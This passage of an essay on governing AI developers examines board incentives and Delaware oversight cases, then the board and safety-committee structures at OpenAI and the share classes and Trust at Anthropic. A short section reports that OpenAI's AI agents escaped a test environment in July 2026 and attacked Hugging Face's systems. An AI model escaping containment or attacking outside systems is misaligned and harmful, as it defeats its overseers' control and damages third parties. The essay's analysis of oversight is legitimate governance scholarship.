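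This finding supports the argument that insiders' knowledge can outweigh their bias, and an AI developer seems a clear case of a company that outsiders struggle to understand. But Duchin and colleagues measured how hard it was to predict profits, and the performance they studied was also financial. Once a developer is listed on the stock market, dozens of analysts may follow its revenue, and an outside director will find it easier to judge whether it is making money. Their forecasts would not help the director learn whether the developer's next model can design a virus, so a board well placed to supervise the company's finances could still be badly placed to supervise its safety.

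A company can make information easier for directors to get if it tests its models in a standard way and reports the results to the board. Two Delaware cases show what can happen when directors never ask for such reports.

### Blue Bell and Boeing

In 2015, a listeria outbreak killed three people who had eaten ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries in Texas. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder sued the directors. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court allowed it to proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

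Directors of Delaware companies seldom face liability for failing to prevent harm, but they breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed about the company's central risks. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was a central risk. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers had received worrying test results in the years before the deaths. The board's minutes contained no sign that anyone had told the directors about these results, though the directors had heard some favourable news about safety.

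Blue Bell had met government food safety rules and its managers discussed operations with the board, but the court did not accept either as a substitute for the directors' own effort. It also doubted the independence of one director, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family. Although he had once voted against the chief executive on a question about the company's leadership, the court thought he might be unable to judge the chief executive impartially in a lawsuit.

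Boeing had a much more distinguished board, and nearly all of its members came from outside the company. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders sue the directors on similar grounds. According to the complaint, no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and employees had no reliable way to raise safety concerns with the directors. Managers told the board about safety when they saw fit, and tended to present the company favorably. Even after the first crash, the directors did not press for their own investigation into whether the aircraft was safe.

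Boeing's directors and insurers settled for $237.5 million. The company also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsman to whom employees could take their concerns.

Neither court held a trial, so both took the shareholders' allegations as true when deciding whether the cases could continue. The outside directors may have owned shares, as most directors of ordinary companies do. But they would not have received the missing reports even if they had owned none. Blue Bell's directors might have acted on the test results if they had seen them, whether or not they owned shares.

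The legal duty is also fairly easy to meet. A board that sets up a safety committee and receives a report every quarter has made an effort, even if the report is poor. The two cases give the directors of an AI developer a good reason to ask for safety information, but not much help in judging whether it is honest or complete.

### What a neutral director needs

In the threshold model, a neutral director achieves little without an independent source of information. The payoffs are the same as before, and risks are spread evenly from 0 to 40%. The director wants to release only AI models with a risk below 10%, but relies on a chief executive who knows each one's true risk. The chief executive calls a model safe whenever its risk is below his or her own, higher threshold.

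If that threshold is 17%, the models that the chief executive calls safe have an average risk of about 8%. This is below 10%, so the director approves them all, and the outcome is the same as if the chief executive had decided alone. If the threshold is 23%, the average is nearly 12%, so a director who knows how biased the chief executive is will refuse every model, including those that really are safe.

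| What the neutral director relies on | What the director approves | Average loss per model |
|---|---|---|
| A chief executive with a threshold of 17% | Every model called safe | 0.056 |
| A chief executive with a threshold of 23%, whom the director trusts | Every model called safe | 0.214 |
| The same chief executive, whom the director distrusts | Nothing | 0.125 |
| An honest test of whether the risk is above or below 15% | Models below 15% | 0.031 |

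The director is equally neutral in all four rows. Only the source of information and the director's trust in it change, and the loss in the worst case is about seven times the loss in the best case.

Directors need their own staff, whom the chief executive cannot dismiss or promote, to run an honest test. Those staff could also insist on regular reports, which Blue Bell's board never did. A committee that can halt a release, such as the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, can use that power sensibly only if it learns about the release in time.

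Directors also need to be able to talk to researchers without an executive in the room. According to Toner, the discussions that ended in Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever brought his concerns to the outside directors. A board should not have to wait for a senior employee to send it a secret memo. If directors spoke to researchers every month, no one would seem disloyal for meeting them. Researchers usually own shares too, so directors would have to hear from several of them to make biased accounts easier to correct.

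Some directors must know enough to tell whether a test result is reassuring only because the test was weak. Staff can explain this, but then the directors are relying on the staff instead of the chief executive. One or two directors who have done such testing could check the explanation, even if the rest had other skills.

A director who spends a day or two a month on the job can read a summary and ask a few questions, but cannot follow a model's testing from start to finish. Taylor and D'Angelo each run another company, and developers now release important models every few months. A developer could pay some directors to work half the week, though this would make them more dependent on their fees. A fixed fee that the chief executive does not control would be less of a problem than shares, because it would not rise if the model went on sale.

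Finally, a director who finds a danger must be able to say so without losing their seat. In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her out. He has denied deceiving the board. Under the rules at the time, he would have needed only three allies on the board to remove her. A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct, would have made such an attempt pointless.

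Making directors impossible to remove protects incompetent ones as well as brave ones, which was Fried and Reiter's complaint about Ben & Jerry's. The power to remove a director could instead belong to people who don't work for the chief executive or owe him their seats. They would need enough information to tell a director who is wrong from one who is merely inconvenient, and therefore some of the same staff and access as the directors they oversee.

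## How OpenAI divides power between its foundation and its business

At OpenAI, a charity's board can dismiss the directors of the business. But nine of the charity's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business, so most of the directors the charity's board can dismiss are its own members. Both boards took on their present roles on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed a restructuring after about a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group.

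### Who appoints and removes the Group's directors

OpenAI set out the main terms in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware's attorney general obtained nearly the same commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The Foundation holds a special class of the Group's shares, called Class N. As long as it keeps these shares, it has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the Group's directors. It can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", and Not For Private Gain, the coalition that opposed the restructuring, calls it non-exclusive. Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director too, though only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

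The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public purpose, sell the company or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares, but it must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

The Foundation's control doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns. At the restructuring, it received 26% of the Group's ordinary equity, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

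Most of the Group's directors must be independent, and the Group's own board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgement. Altman is the only director who works for the company. OpenAI didn't have to replace anyone when the rule took effect because it already described all the other directors as independent, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* noted. Not For Private Gain (2026) repeated its objection to the directors' business ties and rated this requirement "potentially noncompliant".

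Neither the memorandum nor OpenAI's description of its structure covers directors' pay, so it is unclear from them whether outside directors receive shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Altman took no equity in the new company. If the Group pays its directors in shares, most of the Foundation's board has a personal stake in the company that the Foundation controls. The memorandum does not repeat the 2019 rule that let only directors without a stake vote on some conflicts. If the Group listed on the stock market, it would have to publish what it pays its directors, as other listed American companies do.

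### When directors must consider only the mission

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance several interests, but on safety and security issues the Group's charter requires them to consider only the mission. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain called this the most important concession the attorneys general obtained.

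In the threshold model, a director who followed this rule would use the public's threshold, but a director whose hopes bias their estimate of the risk could break the rule without noticing.

The rule's effect also depends on which decisions count as safety and security issues, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Suppose the Group is considering a contract for computing power that it can afford only if it releases new models faster. If the directors treat this as a financial decision, they may weigh shareholders' returns. Once they sign, any delay to a model will threaten the company's ability to pay. The rule would cover later decisions about whether to delay a model, but perhaps not the contract that made delaying so difficult.

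Few people could enforce the rule. Members of the public cannot sue, and investors have little reason to complain that directors cared too much about profit. The Foundation has a reason, but its board would have to act against nine of its own members. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, but the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. The state attorney general's office is investigating a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that assessed the new structure's first year.

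### Nine people on two boards

| Directors in November 2026 | Foundation's board | Group's board |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Votes | Votes |
| Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Vote | Vote |
| Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano | Vote | Observe without a vote |

The nine directors who sit on both boards must serve the mission and the public in their Foundation role. When they act for the Group, they must also consider investors, except on safety and security. These duties conflict when the interests of the Foundation and the Group differ.

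Suppose the Foundation wants thirty of the Group's engineers to check the safety tests on a new model, while the Group wants them to finish the product. The memorandum requires the Group to provide the staff that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two cannot agree, the Foundation's board decides. This right is formally strong, but the same nine directors would be on both sides of the negotiation, and they might never raise a request at the Foundation that they disliked as Group directors.

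The Foundation directors who also sit on the Group's board could withdraw from the Foundation's vote, leaving Kolter and Christiano to decide. Delaware's protection requires a committee of two disinterested directors. If a court treated a seat on the Group's board as a conflict, the Foundation could not have formed that committee until Christiano joined in September 2026.

OpenAI says it kept the boards nearly identical "to avoid fragmented governance". One advantage is that directors who sit on both boards hear about the company's plans before they have to judge them. A wholly separate Foundation board would learn about the business mainly from reports, and might know as little as the directors who first heard of ChatGPT on social media. But the two boards can check each other only if they sometimes disagree, and directors rarely oppose on one board a decision they made on the other.

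The memorandum's remedy for divided loyalty is annual training for the overlapping directors on their duties to each board. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The training may clear up confusion about the law, but it won't do much to influence a director who understands the law and still wants the company to grow.

### Kolter and Christiano

Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum bars the committee's chair from sitting on the Group's board, but lets him attend all meetings of that board and its committees. He must receive the information the Group's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. He would still miss anything management kept from the Group's directors, unless he knew to ask for it.

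The memorandum also required a second Foundation-only director within a year. Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions, and he later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He sits on the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the Group's board.

The attorneys general worded this requirement differently. Delaware asked only for two directors who do not sit on the Group's board, while California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [Foundation] director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. California's wording could mean that someone already on both boards had to give up a seat at the Group, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to that role. Instead, it appointed Christiano, a newcomer.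 The number of directors on both boards rose from seven in June to nine after Vélez and Vince joined in July. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, though it calls this "the bare minimum".

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself in that job from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal does not restrict his work for the Foundation. The Foundation did not say whether he still owned any OpenAI shares from his years as an employee.

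Christiano's views are unusually critical for a company director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

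Christiano counts as co-opted under the measure Coles and colleagues used, because he joined long after Altman became chief executive. His statement is a good reason not to infer from this that he will be compliant. But he and Kolter have two of the eleven votes, so they would need the support of four overlapping directors to win a vote of the full board.

### A charity with most of its wealth in one company

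A Foundation director who owns no shares is still responsible for an institution that does. The Foundation's 26% stake in the Group was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain put its value in September 2026 at close to $200 billion. At that value, a 1% change in the Group's share price changes the value of the stake by about $2 billion. The Foundation announced in March 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

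This conflict is subtler than personal greed because it can affect even a selfless director. If a release makes the Foundation $2 billion richer, the money can pay for medical research, which the director may count in favour of release. The rule for safety decisions does not clearly prevent this. It requires the Group's directors to ignore the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation, but a director could argue that money for good causes is part of benefiting humanity. Such a director would give weight to the share price while sincerely believing that only the mission mattered.

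The Foundation's warrant gives it a further interest in growth, because the warrant pays out only if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The higher the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation will receive. The 2025 price valued the Group at about $500 billion, so if the Group issued no new shares, the warrant would start to pay out at a valuation above $5 trillion.

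Suppose the Group must choose between two plans. The cautious plan is certain to multiply the share price by eight, while the risky plan has an equal chance of multiplying it by sixteen or making the shares worthless. The Foundation's ordinary shares have the same expected value under both plans, but the warrant pays only if the company takes the risk and succeeds. The warrant thus resembles the stock options that Wowak and colleagues linked to product recalls, though a charity's directors don't receive the money themselves.

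According to Transformer, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have given the Foundation more than half of the Group's shares. A larger stake would have funded more charitable work, but it would also have tied the Foundation's wealth more closely to the Group's share price. The Foundation controls the Group through its Class N shares, so it could gradually sell its ordinary shares and buy other investments without giving up control. It would then lose less money if its directors slowed the company down.

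### How the safety committee gained its power

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Its members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to supervise his own safety decisions. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee would make recommendations to the full board and had 90 days to produce the first ones. Sutskever and Jan Leike, another safety researcher, had left the company earlier that month. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting its safety culture in favour of "shiny products", and Fortune (2024) wrote that such criticism could draw scrutiny to Altman's place on the committee.

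Nakasone, a retired general, joined the committee in June. Kolter joined in August, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member. In September the board reorganised the committee without Altman, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. If those three are still on the committee, most of its members are overlapping directors, even with Christiano included.

The memorandum confirmed the powers that the board gave the committee in a resolution of 15 September 2024. The committee oversees safety and security in the development and release of models. It can require changes, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation and the Group also had to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's safety and security actions. OpenAI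 has published neither the resolution nor the contract.

California must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not protect the committee's members from removal. If the Foundation's bylaws still let a majority of directors remove another director, as they did in 2023, the nine directors who sit on both boards could remove Kolter and Christiano without changing the committee's authority.

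### How the committee's power fits with the chief executive's

The committee does not make the first decision on a release. OpenAI assesses dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules that it last updated in April 2025. The process has three steps:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, judges whether the safeguards are strong enough and makes a recommendation.
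2. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, approves or rejects it.
3. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

When OpenAI updated the framework, it wrote that the advisory group's guidance goes to leadership "for final decisions". Because the committee can halt a release, leadership's decisions are final only if the committee does not intervene.

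The committee's power depends on what happens if it does nothing. If the Group needs its approval, a release must wait until the committee has finished reading the evidence, whereas under a veto the release goes ahead unless the committee acts in time. The phrase "approval right" suggests that a release can't proceed without the committee's consent. Kolter also testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had asked for more data "prior to final review", which suggests that models must pass a review. But in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Part-time directors would have far more influence under an approval rule, because management would have to persuade them before it could proceed.

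The committee seems to have few people to help it read the evidence. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee the Group's safety, although the Foundation has hired staff to make grants. When a lawyer asked Taylor in court whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the Group "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". His answer reasonably describes where the researchers work, but the Foundation still needs someone who can check whether the Group ensures safety.

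The committee could instead use the Group's employees, whom the Foundation can borrow for free under the memorandum. They would know the models well, but they would presumably own shares in the Group and return to jobs under its managers, so they would not be the independent staff that a neutral director needs.

### What the committee did in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other releases. He also said that nobody had pushed back. He did not publicly identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. If management accepted a delay of several months, that would be strong evidence that it would comply with an expensive request, but accepting a delay of a few days would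 be weak evidence.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not released the models involved, so the power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack. The committee's remit also covers development, but it is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain the agents. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, but a decision to stop the tests beforehand would have been more useful.

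*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released, and paused some work on it. Critical is the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework and requires safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI also paused much of its model development for two weeks. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

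On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, and OpenAI began a limited release two days later. Its framework did not yet specify safeguards for models this dangerous, because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in August to rewrite the framework, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI was therefore willing to pay for more safety, but it was devising the safeguards while preparing to release the model. In such a case the committee's judgement matters more than usual, since management has no fixed standard to meet.

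Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, cites a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's. The committee presumably approved Astra's release or chose not to stop it, but OpenAI has not published a vote or the committee's reasons. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its approach to safety.

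Later in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's planned successor. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company presented this as its own choice to shelve the model, and its head of safety systems explained the decision. Nothing public suggests that the committee forced the decision, though it may have.

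| Decision | Who publicly took it | Known role of the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays before May 2026 | The committee | Requested both |
| Tests that led to the July attack | Company staff | Unknown before the attack; OpenAI said it would oversee the investigation |
| Two-week pause and restart in August | Management | None made public |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Management | Reportedly had the final say; no published decision |
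| Further training pause in September | Management | None made public |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Management | None made public |

On the public evidence, managers made most of the cautious decisions in 2026. This counts against the view that insiders will always release a model if nobody stops them. However, they made these decisions after an embarrassing attack that led to official investigations, when another failure could have badly hurt the company. Shareholders' interests were closer to the public's than usual, so these decisions do not show what managers would do if caution hurt the company and nobody outside was watching.

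The committee may also have influenced management without issuing an order, because executives who expect it to reject a model have a reason to hold the model back before the committee meets. Outsiders could not tell a strong committee that works this way from a weak one that agrees with whatever management does.

### Critics' verdicts and OpenAI's answers

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with each of 20 commitments from the restructuring. Two were still open at its September assessment, one of them because Christiano had not yet been appointed.

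| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation appoints the Group's directors; the committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee has a contractual approval right; overlapping directors receive training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent audit, pay and nominating committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; giving the Foundation enough resources; a majority of independent directors |
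| Still open | 2 | A second Foundation-only director; a public annual report |

Thirteen of the 20 commitments are in the top two rows, but "presumed" often means only that the critics found no sign of a breach. The three potential breaches concern the directors' motives, information and independence, and the other commitments largely depend on these. The critics rely mainly on the July attack and similar incidents for the potential breach of the rule on considering only the mission. An accident is weak evidence of motive, since a company that cared only about safety could still make a serious mistake.

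*OpenAI Report Card* was harsher, finding that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It accused the company of dissolving four safety teams in about two years, most recently the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, shortly before the attack became public, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The dispute may partly be about whether a reorganised team is still the same team. The safety committee mainly needs to know whether the people who used to assess these risks still do so and can speak to the directors.

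Critics also objected to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second set of safety rules that the company published in May 2026 to meet the basic requirements of California and European Union law. Not For Private Gain called it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework because it lacks, among other things, the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but the stronger promises in the older one depend more on directors willing to insist on them.

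In 2025, OpenAI defended its structure as having "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". In November 2026, it said it now requires a safety review at each stage of a model's development and accepts slower releases as a result. It also presented Christiano's appointment as evidence that it wants directors who will challenge prevailing assumptions.

These are sensible measures, but outsiders cannot check most of them. Christiano himself wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The Group must report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain asked it to disclose in the first report when the committee had required changes or delayed a model, what staff the committee had, and what it knew before the July attack. OpenAI could disclose all three without helping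 competitors or attackers.

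## How Anthropic divides power between trustees, founders and employees

At OpenAI, nine people sit on both the charity's board and the company's. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust do not sit on the company's board, but they elect most of the directors, who supervise the company. For its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic also gave its founders and employees special votes, which may let the two groups overrule the trustees if they act together.

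### Five classes of shares

In the registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic described five classes of shares. Some carry votes but no claim on dividends or on the proceeds if somebody buys the company.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, and generally nothing else | No |
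| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Founders, staff and public investors | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

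Before the listing, the trustees filled four of the board's seven seats, ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under the new structure, the trustees keep their majority and Founder LLC decides who gets the other seats. The investors therefore lost the one seat they had filled by themselves, and Razavi presumably needs the founders' support to stay on the board. The trustees may not be entirely free to fill their own seats either, since thezvi described the arrangement for one of those seats as "trickier".

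The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express. If all seven agree, they cast about 61% of the votes on general matters. They own about 22% of the Class A shares but a smaller fraction of the whole company, because Class N shares also have economic rights. Founder LLC's 50.1% of the vote does not depend on how much of the company the founders own, and issuing new shares won't dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

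The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit explained. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, replacing any who refused, and the board would then vote. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trustees could not remove any other employee either, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

### Trustees without shares, directors with them

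The trustees have no stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect do. The table shows what each director held after the offering, valued at the offer price of $83.

| Director | Elected before the listing by | Shares | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Ordinary shareholders | 237.3 million | $19.7 billion | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Ordinary shareholders | 238.0 million | $19.8 billion | President, chair of the board, member of the nominating committee |
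| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders | None in her own name | None | Partner at Spark Capital, an investor |
| Reed Hastings | Trustees | 9,410 | $0.8 million | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Trustees | 9,410 | $0.8 million | Member of the safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Trustees | 176,050 | $14.6 million | Member of the safety and risk committee |

All the shares listed for Hastings and Liddell, and 6,280 of Narasimhan's, are restricted stock units. Anthropic evidently pays its outside directors at least partly in shares. Such disclosures usually count only shares a person can obtain within 60 days, so the full awards may be larger. Narasimhan holds his other 169,770 shares through Bodhi LLC, a company he controls.

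In 2023 Anthropic said that ordinary boards neglect harm to the public partly because directors are paid in shares. It could have removed that reason for the directors chosen by the trustees by paying them in cash. Liddell and his wife also expressed interest in buying up to $3 million of shares in the offering through a trust. If they bought the full amount, his stake would be almost five times as large.

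Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he has experience deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. Liddell was finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors and also worked in the Trump White House. Unlike Kolter and Christiano on OpenAI's committee, neither has a background in AI safety research, so both would especially need independent staff.

The Trust was created to check management, but its power over the board allowed Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, to join the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to oversee nominations, but exempts a company that one holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trustees can elect most of its board, and KSL reported that the company used the exemption to put her on the committee. She can't impose a candidate on the trustees, because they elect their own directors. But trustees with other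 jobs may rely on the company to suggest candidates, which would let the committee influence their choice.

### A vacancy that can decide a vote

By early October 2026, the trustees had filled only three of their four board seats. Jay Kreps, a software executive, had resigned in May, and loops presumed he had a conflict of interest. In the prospectus, the list of directors' shareholdings also included only three directors chosen by the trustees.

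With six directors, a vote can end in a tie. The charter in force in early October let the chief executive break a tie, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Suppose the three directors chosen by the trustees want to delay a model, while the Amodeis and Razavi want to release it. Dario Amodei's casting vote would release the model. If the trustees had filled the fourth seat with someone who agreed with their other directors, the board would vote four to three for delay. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before the listing, so the tie-breaking rule may have changed.

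The trustees could fill the seat before the vote, but only if they learned of such a dispute in time. Under the October charter, Anthropic had to give them advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. An ordinary release would not necessarily involve such a transfer.

### Who can change or end the Trust

In 2023, Anthropic's founding arrangement let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could still terminate it. Fried and Reiter, who argue that investors should be able to remove guardians, considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's partly because investors had this power.

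The charter that applied in early October 2026 did not give investors the power to override the trustees. It allowed Anthropic to convert the Class T share into an ordinary share, which would end the trustees' right to elect directors, but only if the trustees and supermajorities of several other share classes agreed. loops concluded that the investors' power had to be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published. A second unpublished contract, the voting agreement, might also have limited whom the trustees could appoint.

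Before the listing, a supermajority rule made the Trust's survival depend partly on who owned the shares. A few large investors could have supplied many of the necessary votes. An activist investor could in theory have bought enough shares to help end the Trust, pressed for managers who would put profit first, and then sold the shares at a higher price. The new structure makes this much harder. Google and Amazon receive Class N shares, which normally have no vote, and someone who bought every Class A share that the founders don't own would still have less than 40% of the general votes.

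The listing also gave the founders new power. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, they will largely run Anthropic through the Class F share, and "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust. If that is right, the power to override the trustees has moved from investors to the founders and employees.

### Can founders and employees overrule the trustees?

The design of the Class E shares supports thezvi's reading. They give employees votes on only a few matters, carry no economic rights, and expire when the Class F share does. This would make sense if Anthropic wanted the founders to get the staff's consent before doing something drastic. But on the prospectus's cover, Anthropic describes those matters only as "certain limited matters", so the size of the majority required is uncertain, and the effect of the votes would depend heavily on it.

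| Possible rule for ending the Trust | Who could end it |
|---|---|
| Founder LLC and a majority of Class E votes must both approve | Four founders, with the holders of most Class E votes |
| A simple majority of general votes | Four founders alone |
| 75% of general votes | All seven founders, with holders of about 35% of the other Class A votes |

Thezvi's account best fits a rule that requires the consent of both the founders and the employees. Under that rule, the employees could protect the trustees by refusing to vote with the founders. The simple-majority rule fits the account badly because four founders could end the Trust without the employees.

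How much protection this gives depends on which employees have the votes. Thezvi reports that employees have Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If 300 early employees, out of Anthropic's roughly 5,300, had each pledged 500,000 shares and the other 5,000 had each pledged 5,000, the 300 would have about 86% of the Class E votes. People who have pledged a lot gain less personally from a high share price, which is a reason to give them the votes. But early employees have worked with the founders longest and may find it hardest to side with trustees they barely know.

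The OpenAI staff revolt of 2023 suggests that employees may be a weak check on a popular chief executive. Anthropic's employees could easily side with Dario Amodei if the trustees' directors dismissed him. A majority of the founders would also have to agree, so at least two of the other five would have to join the Amodeis. There would be no majority if three of those five thought the trustees had a good case and a fourth abstained.

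Who can overrule the trustees matters a lot. Investors would mainly use that power to protect their money, but founders would have the strongest reason to use it when the trustees tried to remove them, which is when the Trust's independence matters most.

### When fewer than three founders remain

Founder LLC's majority depends on the founders keeping enough shares. In September 2026, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* relayed a report that the founders would have 50.1% of the votes as long as three of them kept a minimum number of shares. The plan resembled the way Palantir's founders control that software company.

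The founders' control could become more concentrated before it ended. Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, as Financial Express explained, so if only three remained, any two could direct 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes. If the Amodei siblings were among the three, they could do this by themselves.

Once too few founders qualify, the Class F and Class E shares disappear, and holders of Class A shares would decide the elections for seats the trustees don't fill. The board would also divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would elect only about a third of the directors each year. A hostile buyer who won every vote would need two annual elections to replace a majority of a seven-member board, even if the trustees no longer had any seats. While the trustees kept their seats, the buyer could win at most three.

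Thezvi therefore expects the Trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave. The trustees would then have more power than they do now, and fewer people could correct them. Anthropic also planned for the Class T share to end or pass to someone else, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reported that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public-benefit purpose. But a new holder of the Class T share could choose directors who gave that purpose little weight, because the law gives directors wide discretion in balancing it against profit.

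### What a pledge to charity does to a founder's incentives

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Chris Olah leads the company's research on how AI models work internally, known as interpretability. After the offering he held 239,504,042 shares, including options and restricted stock units. The figures below use the offer price and are before taxes and the cost of exercising his options.

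| Olah's holding | Shares | Value at $83 | Value of a 10% price move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pledge | 239.5 million | $19.9 billion | $1.99 billion |
| The 80% for charity | 191.6 million | $15.9 billion | $1.59 billion |
| The 20% that he would keep | 47.9 million | $4.0 billion | $0.40 billion |

The pledge reduces his personal financial interest in the share price by four-fifths, but he would still gain or lose about $400 million if the price changed by 10%.

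How much a donor still wants a high share price depends on how much he or she values the causes it would fund. Suppose a founder values a dollar given to charity at a fraction w of a dollar kept. After the pledge, the founder's interest in the share price is

0.2 + 0.8w

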